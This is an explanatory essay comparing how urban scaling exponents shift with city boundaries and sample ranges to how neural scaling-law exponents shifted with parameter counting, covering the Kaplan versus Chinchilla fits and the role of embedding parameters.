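# What disputes over urban scaling exponents teach about extrapolating neural scaling laws

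## What do urban and neural scaling laws say, and what does an exponent mean?

A scaling law is a formula that links some property of a system to its size. Urban scaling laws link a city's wages, patents, roads or crimes to its population. Neural scaling laws link the prediction error of an artificial neural network, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to the network's size, the amount of training text and the computing power used in training. Researchers in both fields usually build these formulas from power laws, and they argue mostly about one number in them, the scaling exponent. Urban researchers have argued about theirs since an influential 2007 paper. The best-known exponents for language models date from 2020 and 2022, and AI companies have since planned very large investments around them. The two fields share hardly any subject matter, but both face the statistical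 problem of how far to trust an exponent fitted to data of limited range, so an objection raised in one field is worth trying in the other.

### Power laws and straight lines

A power law is a relation of the form

Y = aX^b

where X is the size of the thing, Y is the property of interest, b is the scaling exponent and a is the prefactor. Multiplying X by a fixed factor always multiplies Y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size: doubling X multiplies Y by 2^b. With b = 1, Y doubles as well. With b above 1 it more than doubles, and urban researchers call the relation superlinear. With b below 1 they call it sublinear.

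A power law and simple proportion give very different results over a large change in size. *Urban Scaling Laws* (Ribeiro and Netto, 2024) illustrates this with a drug dose. If 1 millilitre suits a 40-gram mouse, proportional reasoning gives a litre for a 40-kilogram human, who is a thousand times heavier. But an animal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so the human uses only about 178 times as much energy as the mouse.

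Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into the equation of a straight line:

log Y = log a + b log X

On logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a quantity by the same factor, b is the slope of the line and a sets its height. Suppose total wages are $2 billion a year in a city of 100,000 people and $26.4 billion in a city of a million. Population differs by a factor of 10, which is one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Wages differ by a factor of 13.2, which is 1.12 units, so the slope is 1.12.

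Two cities fix a line exactly, but three hundred cities scatter around one. Researchers then usually turn to ordinary least squares: they choose the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Writing x and y for the logarithms of X and Y, the slope of that line is

b = (mean of xy − mean of x × mean of y) / (mean of x² − (mean of x)²)

or, in words, how much x and y vary together divided by how much x varies by itself. Since the distances are differences of logarithms, they correspond to percentages. A town and a metropolis that both earn 20% more than the fitted value lie equally far above the line, and each counts as one point whatever its population. The fit also yields a margin of error for the slope. In most urban studies, as Goff, in *Urban Scaling Reconsidered*, describes them, researchers infer superlinear or sublinear scaling when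 the 95% confidence interval for b does not contain 1.

### The urban claim

A group around the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West gave urban scaling its present form. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) collected figures for cities in the United States, China and Europe and used least squares to fit each quantity as a power law of population. The exponents fell into three groups. Infrastructure, such as road surface and electrical cable, had exponents near 0.8. Household needs, such as housing and domestic water, had exponents near 1. Wages, patents, economic output, serious crime and new AIDS cases had exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3.

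| Quantity | Place and year | Cities | Exponent (95% interval) | Change per head when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.27 (1.25 to 1.29) | +21% |
| Gross domestic product | EU, 1999–2003 | 196 | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.46) | +20% |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 287 | 1.16 (1.11 to 1.18) | +12% |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 361 | 1.12 (1.09 to 1.13) | +8.7% |
| Total housing | US, 1990 | 316 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) | 0% |
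| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 29 | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.92) | −11% |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 318 | 0.77 (0.74 to 0.81) | −15% |

The last column is calculated from the exponent b. Y is a total for the whole city, so the amount per head is Y divided by X, which equals aX^(b−1). For wages, b − 1 is 0.12, and 2^0.12 is 1.087, so a city with twice the population has, on average, 8.7% higher wages per head.

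Even specialists misstate this step. *Universities Scale Like Cities*, a study that applies the urban method to universities, equates an exponent of 1.15 with a per-head gain of about 15% at every doubling, but the correct figure is 11%. Bettencourt used the same shorthand in an interview with Carroll (2026), *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self Organizing Cities*, where he gave 16% per doubling for a theoretical exponent of 7/6, which implies 12%. The shorthand comes from a rule that holds only for small changes. As Ribeiro and Netto show by differentiating the power law, 1% more people goes with about 1.15% more output when b is 1.15, which is about 0.15% more per head. Multiplying that per-head figure up to 15% for a doubling overstates the gain, because a population doubles in about 70 successive steps of 1%, and 70 gains of 0.15% compound to 11%.

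A small error in an exponent also produces a larger error in the prediction as the difference in size grows. An exponent of 1.12 implies that wages per head are 74% higher in a city of 10 million than in a city of 100,000. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.09 and 1.13, imply 51% and 82%. For European economic output, the interval runs from 1.09 to 1.46, so output per head in the larger city could be anywhere from about 1.5 times to more than eight times that in the smaller one.

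Bettencourt and his co-authors also claimed that the exponents are much the same across nations and periods, and that cities are in this sense scaled versions of one another. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn, 2013) states that the prefactor varies between countries and over time while the exponent stays nearly constant, so a whole country can grow richer without any change in the slope. Ribeiro and Netto plot the economic output of Brazilian and American cities together, and the data form two nearly parallel lines at different heights. They also show more than 550 published exponents from 70 papers, which cluster around 0.85, 1 and 1.15 for the three groups. The clusters support the classification, though exponents vary within each one, and averaging over many papers cannot correct an error that most of them share.

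### The neural formulas

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training tunes the parameters to improve the predictions. The loss is the model's average prediction error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

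Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found a separate power law for each kind of scale:

L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), D the number of training tokens and C the training compute. The compute formula assumes that the model is the best size for its compute budget. Each formula applies when the other resources are plentiful. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that take the place of the prefactor. Their values depend on how the researchers split text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

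Loss falls slowly as scale grows, so these lines slope very gently downwards. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a reduction of about 5%. Doubling the data reduces the loss by about 6%, and doubling the compute by a little over 3%. Halving the loss by increasing parameters alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger, and halving it by increasing compute would take about a million times as much compute.

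Kaplan and colleagues also joined parameters and data in one formula:

L = [(N₀/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D₀/D]^α_D

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. It describes what happens when one resource runs short. By their estimate, a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

All these formulas let the loss sink towards zero as scale grows without limit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but expected one eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula that most researchers now start from has a floor built in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and proposed

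L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is called the Chinchilla form, after the model built to test it. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B are prefactors, and α and β are exponents.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the parameter term to 10^−0.34, or about 46%, of its previous value. The total loss falls much less. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, their fitted values give an irreducible loss of 1.69, a parameter term of 0.19 and a data term of 0.14, for a total of 2.02. Raising the number of parameters to 70 billion cuts the parameter term to 0.09 and lowers the total loss by 5%, to 1.92.

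For this reason, the Chinchilla form's α of 0.34 does not make it a steeper law than Kaplan's, whose exponent is 0.076. Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss, whereas α applies only to the part that more parameters can remove. On logarithmic axes, the Kaplan form is a straight line, while the Chinchilla form is a curve that flattens as it nears its floor. In the example above, the slope of the whole loss at 7 billion parameters is only about 0.03.

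The floor also complicates the fitting. Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they cannot subtract it and run least squares on the rest. They have to estimate E, A, B, α and β together by numerical search. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the search in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using data reconstructed from one of the original graphs, and got an α of 0.35 and an irreducible loss of 1.82. With their values, the same tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss from 2.07 to 1.97. The two fits give the same improvement but differ in how much further the loss could fall.

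Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula chiefly for dividing a budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections, so C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed C can buy a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. Adding 1% to the parameters while removing 1% of the tokens lowers the parameter term by α% and raises the data term by β%. At the best split the two changes cancel:

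αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Researchers call a model with this split compute-optimal. The fitted values give powers of 0.46 and 0.54, and Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods gave almost exactly 0.5 for each. With powers of 0.5, a developer who has ten times the compute should make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended factors of 5.5 for the model and 1.8 for the text.

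The Chinchilla model followed this advice, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with nearly the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters and about 1 token per parameter. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. Researchers still fit the formula, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs (2026)* uses it as a test case for making such fits with fewer resources.

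### What counts as one data point

Every fitted slope depends on the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one data point. For cities, it might be a municipality, a county or a whole commuting region. Bettencourt's group chose commuting regions, such as the metropolitan statistical areas of the US census, because it regards a city as a set of people who interact rather than a legal boundary. Barthelemy (2019), in *The Statistical Physics of Cities*, notes that the field has no universal definition of a city.

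For language models the unit is often one completed training run, but not every study counts every run. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* keeps only the lowest-loss run for each pair of model size and data size, out of many trained with different settings. Its curve therefore describes well-tuned models and lies below the average over all the runs. Other studies use a released model, a task or a single query as the unit. Some fit their curve to a training ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained with one recipe. Others compare models within a family, which one developer releases in several sizes with shared data and training recipe, or pool models from many developers. Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. Some use loss, which measures only how well a model predicts text, and others use performance on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or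 writing code.

A cross-sectional exponent is the slope across many units at one date. All the exponents in the table above are cross-sectional. A longitudinal exponent is the slope for one unit as it grows. The two need not be equal, since a city of two million may be richer per head than a city of one million without the smaller city becoming richer as it expands. Writers on cities have nonetheless used cross-sectional exponents to predict how individual cities will change. In Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There*, Bettencourt said that the laws suggest how "your city will behave as it grows", and the 2007 paper made a similar claim for cities that gain or lose population.

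A training ladder is also a cross-section, since each model on it has a fixed size. Following one model through its training gives something closer to a longitudinal record, and the slope of that record can differ from the cross-sectional slope. Training schedules reduce the size of each update as the planned end approaches, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ends at that point. The analogy with cities is only partial, because a developer can choose the schedule and repeat the run.

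Extrapolation means using a fitted law to predict beyond the range of its data. Neural scaling laws exist largely for this purpose, since developers can seldom afford to train their largest models more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues used compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 operations in one of their three methods, then applied the result to Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times larger. The success of Chinchilla supports the split they recommended between parameters and data, but predicting the loss itself is a harder test. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System (2026)*, the Chinchilla form describes the original data well, but its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

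### Grounds for comparing the two fields

Both fields extrapolate from narrow ranges of data. The largest cities have tens of millions of people, and figures are rarely available for places with fewer than 1,000 to 10,000, so the usable data span three or four factors of ten in population, by Bettencourt and colleagues' 2013 count. The models of Hoffmann and colleagues span a little over two factors of ten in parameters and two in tokens. The similarity is weaker for compute, where the trends Kaplan and colleagues reported span eight factors of ten.

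Noise also matters in both. Population accounts for 72% of the variation in the logarithm of patents among American cities, and much of the rest is local history. Training runs are far less noisy. Kaplan and colleagues found that two networks of similar size but very different shape came within 3% of each other in loss. But loss falls so slowly with size that 50% more parameters would produce only about a 3% difference, so modest noise can still obscure the slope.

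Large decisions depend on these exponents. If wages per head rise with city size everywhere, ranking cities by wages per head favours big cities simply because they are big. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) argued in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* that governments should instead judge a city by how far it lies above or below the scaling line. In AI, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie connects the faith of OpenAI and its rivals in scaling to the boom in data-centre construction, on which Morgan Stanley expected the world to spend $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. In *AI's Scale* (2026), he cautions that the scaling laws are "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics". Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that the laws do not always carry over to other network designs and training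 methods.

The two fields resemble each other only in their statistics. Unlike separate training runs, cities affect each other through trade and migration. An experimenter can also train the same network at ten sizes, but cannot double Chicago's population to see what happens. The proposed explanations differ too. Bettencourt derives urban exponents from the way people meet in two-dimensional space, while *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives neural exponents from regularities in text. A direct published comparison of urban and neural exponents is hard to find. The nearest is *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016), which compares Bettencourt's model of cities with computer systems and appeared four years before Kaplan's neural exponents. Parallels between the two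 disputes are therefore inferences from shared statistics, and each needs checking against the neural data.

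## What happened to urban exponents when city boundaries were redrawn?

The urban exponents that Bettencourt's group published in 2007 relied on a single definition of the city in each country. An obvious check is to redraw the city boundaries around the same people, wages and roads, then fit the line again. Researchers at University College London did this thousands of times, first for England and Wales and then for France. Some exponents hardly changed, but others moved from one side of 1 to the other.

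### England and Wales, built up from wards

In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015) built cities from the 8,850 wards of England and Wales, small electoral districts with similar populations. They chose a density threshold between 1 and 40 people per hectare and joined all neighbouring wards that reached it. A low threshold gives sprawling clusters that take in several towns, and a high one leaves only city cores. They then set a minimum population, from zero to 150,000, for a cluster to count as a commuting centre, and split smaller clusters back into wards. Finally, they attached each ward to the cluster that drew most of its commuters, if the share commuting there passed a further threshold. At a threshold of 100% the dense cores stay as they are, while at 0% a single commuter is enough to attach a ward, and the cities cover almost the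 whole country. Arcaute and colleagues report more than 20,000 urban systems, although the settings they list give 4,200 combinations.

The main results use a minimum density of 14 people per hectare, just above the level at which Liverpool and Manchester merge. This produces 535 clusters, which match the built-up land in satellite images. The exponent for total income was 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.02, compared with 1.12 for American wages. The exponent for road area was also 1.00, compared with 0.83 for German road surface. Adding every ward that sends at least 30% of its commuters to a city raised the income exponent only to 1.01 and the road exponent only to 1.04. The exponents for most of the 30 indicators stayed near 1, but the one for green space rose from 0.95 to 1.23 when the commuter wards were added.

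The exponent for patents depended on which towns were in the sample. Patents scaled superlinearly when the minimum size was 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000, Arcaute and colleagues could not reject linearity. Their supplement gives an exponent of 0.98 for the 100 cities above the larger cutoff, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.13. That interval excludes the American figure of 1.27, so the change was more than a loss of precision. Some sizeable cities had no patents in the data, which is a problem for any fit on logarithmic axes because zero has no logarithm.

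The income exponent was stable across the whole range of density and commuting thresholds, but its value was not the one the urban scaling hypothesis predicted. Arcaute and colleagues suspect that London is part of the reason for this mismatch. London outperforms the rest of the country on most indicators, and other cities may be so closely tied to it that they no longer work as separate economies. The thousands of boundary systems are not independent tests, because they all regroup the same wards.

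### France and the modifiable areal unit problem

France has two official definitions of a city. An urban unit is a group of communes, the smallest administrative districts, that share a built-up area with gaps of less than 200 metres between buildings. A metropolitan area is an urban unit with more than 1,500 jobs, plus the communes that send more than 40% of their commuters to it. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (Cottineau, Hatna and colleagues, 2015) reports an exponent for manufacturing jobs of 1.175 across urban units and 0.849 across metropolitan areas, with narrow intervals around both. When population doubles, manufacturing jobs per head rise by 13% across urban units and fall by 10% across metropolitan areas.

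To see what lay between the two, Cottineau and colleagues adapted the English method to about 36,000 communes and produced 4,914 city definitions. The table gives the lowest and highest exponents they obtained for some of their indicators.

| Quantity in French cities | Lowest exponent | Highest exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Dwellings | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Managers and professionals | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| Manufacturing jobs | 0.83 | 1.25 |
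| Research jobs | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Road length | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| Urban area | 0.33 | 1.29 |

The most extreme exponents call for some caution, because only 756 of the 4,914 definitions resemble those in ordinary use, and the lowest exponent for area comes from very dense cores with no commuter belt. But an area exponent of about 1.2 came from a fairly ordinary kind of metropolitan area, and the French statistical office publishes both of the definitions that give conflicting results for manufacturing jobs.

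Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. A statistic computed from areas can change when someone redraws the areas, even if the people and jobs stay where they are. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 1,000 factory jobs and a city of a million has 100,000. On a log-log plot, the slope between them is 1. Now suppose both boundaries are widened to include commuters, which adds nobody to the town but adds 500,000 residents and no factory jobs to the city. The jobs still differ by a factor of 100, but the populations now differ by a factor of 150, so the slope falls to 0.92. If the wider boundaries had instead added 50% to both populations, the slope would have stayed at 1 and only the prefactor would have changed.

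So a new boundary changes the exponent only if its effect varies with city size. Suppose it multiplies population by a factor proportional to X^c and the quantity Y by a factor proportional to X^d. An exponent of b then becomes

(b + d) / (1 + c)

This helps to explain the French results. A wider boundary takes in homes along with people, so for dwellings d is close to c, and an exponent of 1 stays at 1. Suburbs add a lot of land but few people, so for area c and d can differ widely. Because the formula is just arithmetic, it holds for any power law, including one where X is the number of parameters in a neural network and researchers disagree about which to count.

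In France, the minimum population for counting a place as a city affected the exponents of most indicators more than the boundaries did. Raising this minimum drops small towns from the sample without moving any boundary. Under one choice of density and commuting criteria, France has 1,172 cities, but only 98 have more than 50,000 people. Manufacturing jobs scale superlinearly with population when small towns are included, but linearly or sublinearly when the sample is limited to larger places. If a single power law covered all sizes, any part of the range would give the same slope apart from noise.

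Railway stations show how such a dependence can arise. Nearly every French town has one station, so stations per head fall steeply with size among small towns. Among places with more than 20,000 people, the number of stations grows almost in proportion to population. Cottineau and colleagues also found that the two official definitions begin to agree on jobs and other socioeconomic quantities above 50,000 residents, because most of the disagreement comes from the wide scatter among small places.

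### Carbon dioxide

A wrong exponent does more harm when policy depends on whether it is above or below 1. If emissions grow more slowly than population (sublinear scaling), big cities emit less per person and a government might encourage them. It might discourage them if emissions grow faster than population (superlinear scaling).

*Does Size Matter?* (Fragkias, Lobo and colleagues, 2013) combined Vulcan, a national inventory of fossil-fuel emissions, with 942 American metropolitan and micropolitan areas, which are labour-market regions made up of whole counties. It found that emissions scaled with population with an exponent of 0.93 for 1999 to 2008. *Large cities are less green* (Oliveira, Andrade and Makse, 2014) used the same inventory for 2002, but defined cities by dividing the country into squares about a kilometre wide, keeping those above a population threshold and joining the ones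 that lay close together. The exponent, averaged over many settings, was 1.46, but it dropped to 0.92 when the study used metropolitan areas instead. An exponent of 1.46 means that a city ten times larger emits nearly three times as much per head, while 0.92 means that it emits 17% less.

Oliveira and colleagues attribute the problem to how metropolitan areas are defined. The metropolitan area of a small city such as Flagstaff, Arizona, includes large stretches of nearly empty county, and all emissions there count towards the city. This inflates the figures for small cities more than for large ones and flattens the slope. But their own method may err in the opposite direction. The inventory's squares are ten kilometres wide, and they spread each square's emissions evenly over its area. A town that fills a twentieth of a square is therefore assigned a twentieth of the square's emissions, even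 if it produces most of them, while a metropolis that fills whole squares is assigned all of their emissions. That would understate small towns' emissions and make the slope too steep.

Louf and Barthelemy (2014), in *Scaling*, showed the same reversal for transport emissions alone. Emissions per person rose sharply with population when cities were defined as the census bureau's urban areas, but fell slightly when they were defined as its wider metropolitan units. They wrote that one should conclude "nothing" from this without a convincing model of why the two results differ, because "Conclusions cannot safely be drawn from data analysis alone." They regarded policy advice based on such exponents as guesswork.

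They also objected that some earlier researchers had estimated traffic emissions from the distance people commute, which misses the fuel they burn in congestion. Barthelemy later suggested that a better model might combine a large term proportional to population with a small superlinear term from congestion. The slope of a straight line fitted to such a sum would depend on the range of city sizes in the data.

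More data have not ended the dispute. *Cities as nuclei of sustainability?* (2013) reports that emissions scale superlinearly in poorer countries and linearly or sublinearly in richer ones. *Effects of changing population or density on urban carbon dioxide emissions* (2019) attributes much of the disagreement to boundaries, methods of estimating emissions, and the habit of treating population and land area as unrelated. In *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, Yang, Grammer and colleagues (2026) fitted American emissions using four current sets of city boundaries and again got some exponents above 1 and some below. *Population size and centrality effects on NO2 air pollution* (2026) traces how nitrogen dioxide pollution changes with distance from the centre of European cities, and concludes that the exponent depends largely on where one draws the outer limit.

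### The case for functional cities

Bettencourt's group agrees that the exponent depends on the spatial unit but holds that critics have often used the wrong unit. In their 2013 paper, they argue that many administrative units are not cities. They see a city as a network of contacts, so they prefer to use a unified labour market, made up of a core and the districts whose residents commute to it. They call this unit a functional city.

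Bettencourt and colleagues also derive how a wrong choice of urban unit would bias the slope. Suppose wages equal a × population^1.12, and a statistician merges two separate cities of 500,000 into one unit. The merged wages are 2 × a × 500,000^1.12, whereas a real city of a million would have a × 1,000,000^1.12. The ratio is 2^(1−1.12), or 0.92, so the merged unit lies 8% below the line. For a sublinear quantity with an exponent of 0.83, such as road surface, the same merger puts the unit 13% above the line. Since merged units tend to be among the largest in the sample, they pull both slopes towards 1. The approximate formula in Bettencourt and colleagues' derivation gets the direction of the bias right, but its shortfall grows with the size of the merged cities, whereas adding the wages directly gives 8% for two equal cities of any size.

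Splitting a city has a less predictable effect on the slope. If a city of a million with uniform wages per head is split into ten districts of 100,000, each district has wages 32% above those of a genuine town of its size, and ten such points at the small end flatten the slope. Real districts differ, and Bettencourt and colleagues show that the bias can go either way. The slope falls if the more populous districts are poorer, and can rise if they are richer. It also falls when income data refer to the place of work, because a business district with few residents then appears very rich.

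The European Union and the OECD had meanwhile defined functional areas by common rules. In *Urban Scaling in Europe*, Bettencourt and Lobo (2015) used these areas to test exponents they had derived in advance from their theory. No country had enough large cities for a precise estimate. Spain had 8 with more than 500,000 people, and Germany had 24. Bettencourt and Lobo therefore pooled 102 cities from 12 countries, after subtracting each country's average from the logarithms of its cities' figures to remove differences in national wealth.

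| Quantity in European cities | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic product | 1.17 | 1.17 (1.11 to 1.22) |
| Employment | 1.00 | 1.02 (1.00 to 1.05) |
| Urbanised area | 0.83 | 0.93 (0.88 to 0.98) |
| Patents | 1.17 | 1.13 (0.91 to 1.34) |

The exponent for economic output matches the prediction almost exactly, and its interval excludes 1. Urbanised area scales sublinearly, as the theory requires, but its interval excludes the predicted exponent. Bettencourt and Lobo point out that the predicted line passes close to London and Paris, while the fitted line misses them. The interval for patents includes both the predicted exponent and no effect of city size, and the patent data omit Britain and Poland. In the dispute over British patents, they reply that British inventors file most of their patents in the United States, and that including these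 shows a strong advantage for large cities.

For Britain alone, output had an exponent of 1.12, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.25. This seems to contradict the flat income exponent that Arcaute and colleagues found, but their study estimated household income in 535 places, many of them small towns, while this one measured the output of 15 large urban economies. Because the studies differ in these ways as well as in their boundaries, comparing them cannot show that better boundaries changed the exponent.

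### Does the right unit settle the matter?

Statisticians in the US and Europe defined functional cities for purposes other than defending a scaling exponent, and the US Census Bureau has drawn metropolitan areas since the 1950s. The prediction for output could therefore have failed on these units, but it held. Economists have their own reasons for preferring them. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (2025) describes functional areas as the most accurate definition economically, though statisticians usually build them by hand and only for larger places.

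A labour market has no sharp boundary. The French office sets its threshold at 40% of commuters, Arcaute and colleagues take 30% as the usual figure, and the American bureau works in whole counties. Cottineau and colleagues found that French road length and urban area change scaling regime at a commuting threshold of about 40%, so two statisticians who both accept the functional principle could report opposite results for them. Carbon dioxide exponents for functional units also fall on both sides of 1. *More from Less?* (2020) cites an exponent of 1.12 for 102 European metropolitan areas, compared with the American 0.93.

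Bettencourt and Lobo state that their theory predicts exponents only for functional cities, not for municipalities or counties. This limit is legitimate only if researchers fix the unit before they see the slope. If they treat every failed prediction as proof of a bad boundary, the reasoning is circular and no result can count against the theory. Arcaute and colleagues did test an official functional definition, the European Union's Larger Urban Zones, and did not find the expected superlinear exponents there either. Bettencourt and Lobo object that older European definitions of this kind were inconsistent between countries. That matters less for a comparison within England and Wales, although 21 zones make a weak test.

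The minimum city size is another difficulty. In its strongest form, the hypothesis of Bettencourt and colleagues is that scaling holds from villages to megacities, with no lower or upper size limit. The European test included only cities of at least 500,000 people, well above the range in which the French definitions conflicted most. Its results support the predicted exponent for the output of large cities but not the stronger claim, and they leave the exponents for patents and emissions unsettled.

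Even when the list of cities is agreed, the exponent can depend on which trips are counted. In Australia, *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) found an exponent of 1.15 for total commuting distance when it counted trips of under 50 kilometres, and 1.06 when it counted trips of up to 250 kilometres. Researchers often choose the unit of analysis based on the available data. *Larger cities, more commuters, more crime?* (2025) uses British crime-prevention partnerships as its cities because crime figures and policy exist at that level.

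Some of the critics have looked for a better boundary. *On the problem of boundaries and scaling for urban street networks* (Masucci, Arcaute and colleagues, 2015) proposes finding a city's natural edge from the way clusters of street junctions grow. Yang and colleagues ignore city limits and fit exponents to more than five million one-kilometre squares across the United States. At that scale, emissions from homes and road traffic are clearly sublinear, with an exponent of 0.75. But the exponents also depend on the size of the squares. As Yang and colleagues enlarged them to 20 kilometres, the exponents for buildings rose towards the values for whole cities and the exponent for streets fell.

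Cottineau and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that a single best definition of a city exists, and suggest choosing one to suit the quantity under study. They also think a good model of cities should reproduce how the exponent changes as the boundary moves, not only its value for one boundary.

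## What counts as a model's size, and how much does the counting matter?

Urban researchers disagree about which people and districts to count as part of a city. AI researchers have similarly disputed which parameters to count toward a model's size, and an early choice of what to count helped produce a misleading scaling exponent.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters grows as training compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. With 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan's exponent implies about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the training tokens, while Hoffmann's implies about 32 times as many of both.

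Before 2022, developers used most of their extra compute to make models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but neither trained on more than 300 billion tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed Chinchilla's to reach the same loss. The gap grows with scale, but nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

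Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which supported the lower exponent but did not explain why two careful studies of the same kind of network had produced such different estimates.

### The parameters Kaplan left out

A language model begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of each list is the model's width. Kaplan and colleagues left this table, and a similar one for token positions, out of their parameter count because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when the count included embeddings, but nearly all fell on a single curve when it didn't.

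Pearce and Song (2024) showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* how this choice could raise the exponent. Their main argument used only the formulas and model sizes published in the two earlier studies, so it needed no new training runs.

They began by relating the two ways of counting. A network with l layers and width d has about 12ld² parameters outside its embeddings. Designers tend to keep the ratio of width to depth roughly fixed, so this number grows as d³. The embedding table has one row per vocabulary token and d columns, so it grows only as d, which is the cube root of the rest. Writing N for the parameters outside the embeddings, the relation is

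total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted the constant to the models in Hoffmann's study, which had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. They also fitted the power and got 0.34, close to the expected one third.

Next, they put this total into the Chinchilla form. They replaced the number of tokens with C/(6N), where C, like Kaplan's compute, leaves out the embeddings:

L = E + A/(N + 47,491 × N^(1/3))^α + B/(C/6N)^β

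Finding the N that gives the lowest loss for each C then shows how the best model size grows with compute. This relationship is a curve on logarithmic axes, so it is not a power law, and its slope depends on where one measures it. The values below follow from Pearce and Song's formulas, with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data.

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the whole model | Local exponent for the best model size |
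|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |

The slope is steep among small models because Kaplan's parameter count excludes embeddings. In a model with 1 million parameters outside its embeddings, adding 1% to those parameters enlarges the whole model by only 0.45%, but at fixed compute it still reduces the training tokens by 1%. In larger models, the same increase enlarges the whole model by almost 1%. Adding parameters therefore seems more worthwhile as compute budgets rise, and the best size seems to climb quickly.

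In the last step, Pearce and Song simulated 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan's group had used, and fitted a single straight line. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants. So even if the Chinchilla law were exactly true, a researcher using Kaplan's models and way of counting parameters would have found an exponent near 0.73.

They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not. Two later studies found a similar gap. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained two-layer networks and got 0.74 without embeddings, but nearly equal growth in parameters and tokens with them. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, studied networks whose units pass on only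 zeros and ones. They counted the parameters of the same runs in three ways and got exponents of 0.75 without vocabulary tables, 0.62 with only the output table and 0.56 with both.

All three lines fitted about equally well, with an R² of around 0.996, so the researchers could not have chosen a count by closeness of fit. Their experiment covers only four compute budgets, and leaving out one at a time gives values between 0.53 and 0.62 for the last exponent. That range is still narrower than the gap between the exponents for the first and last counts.

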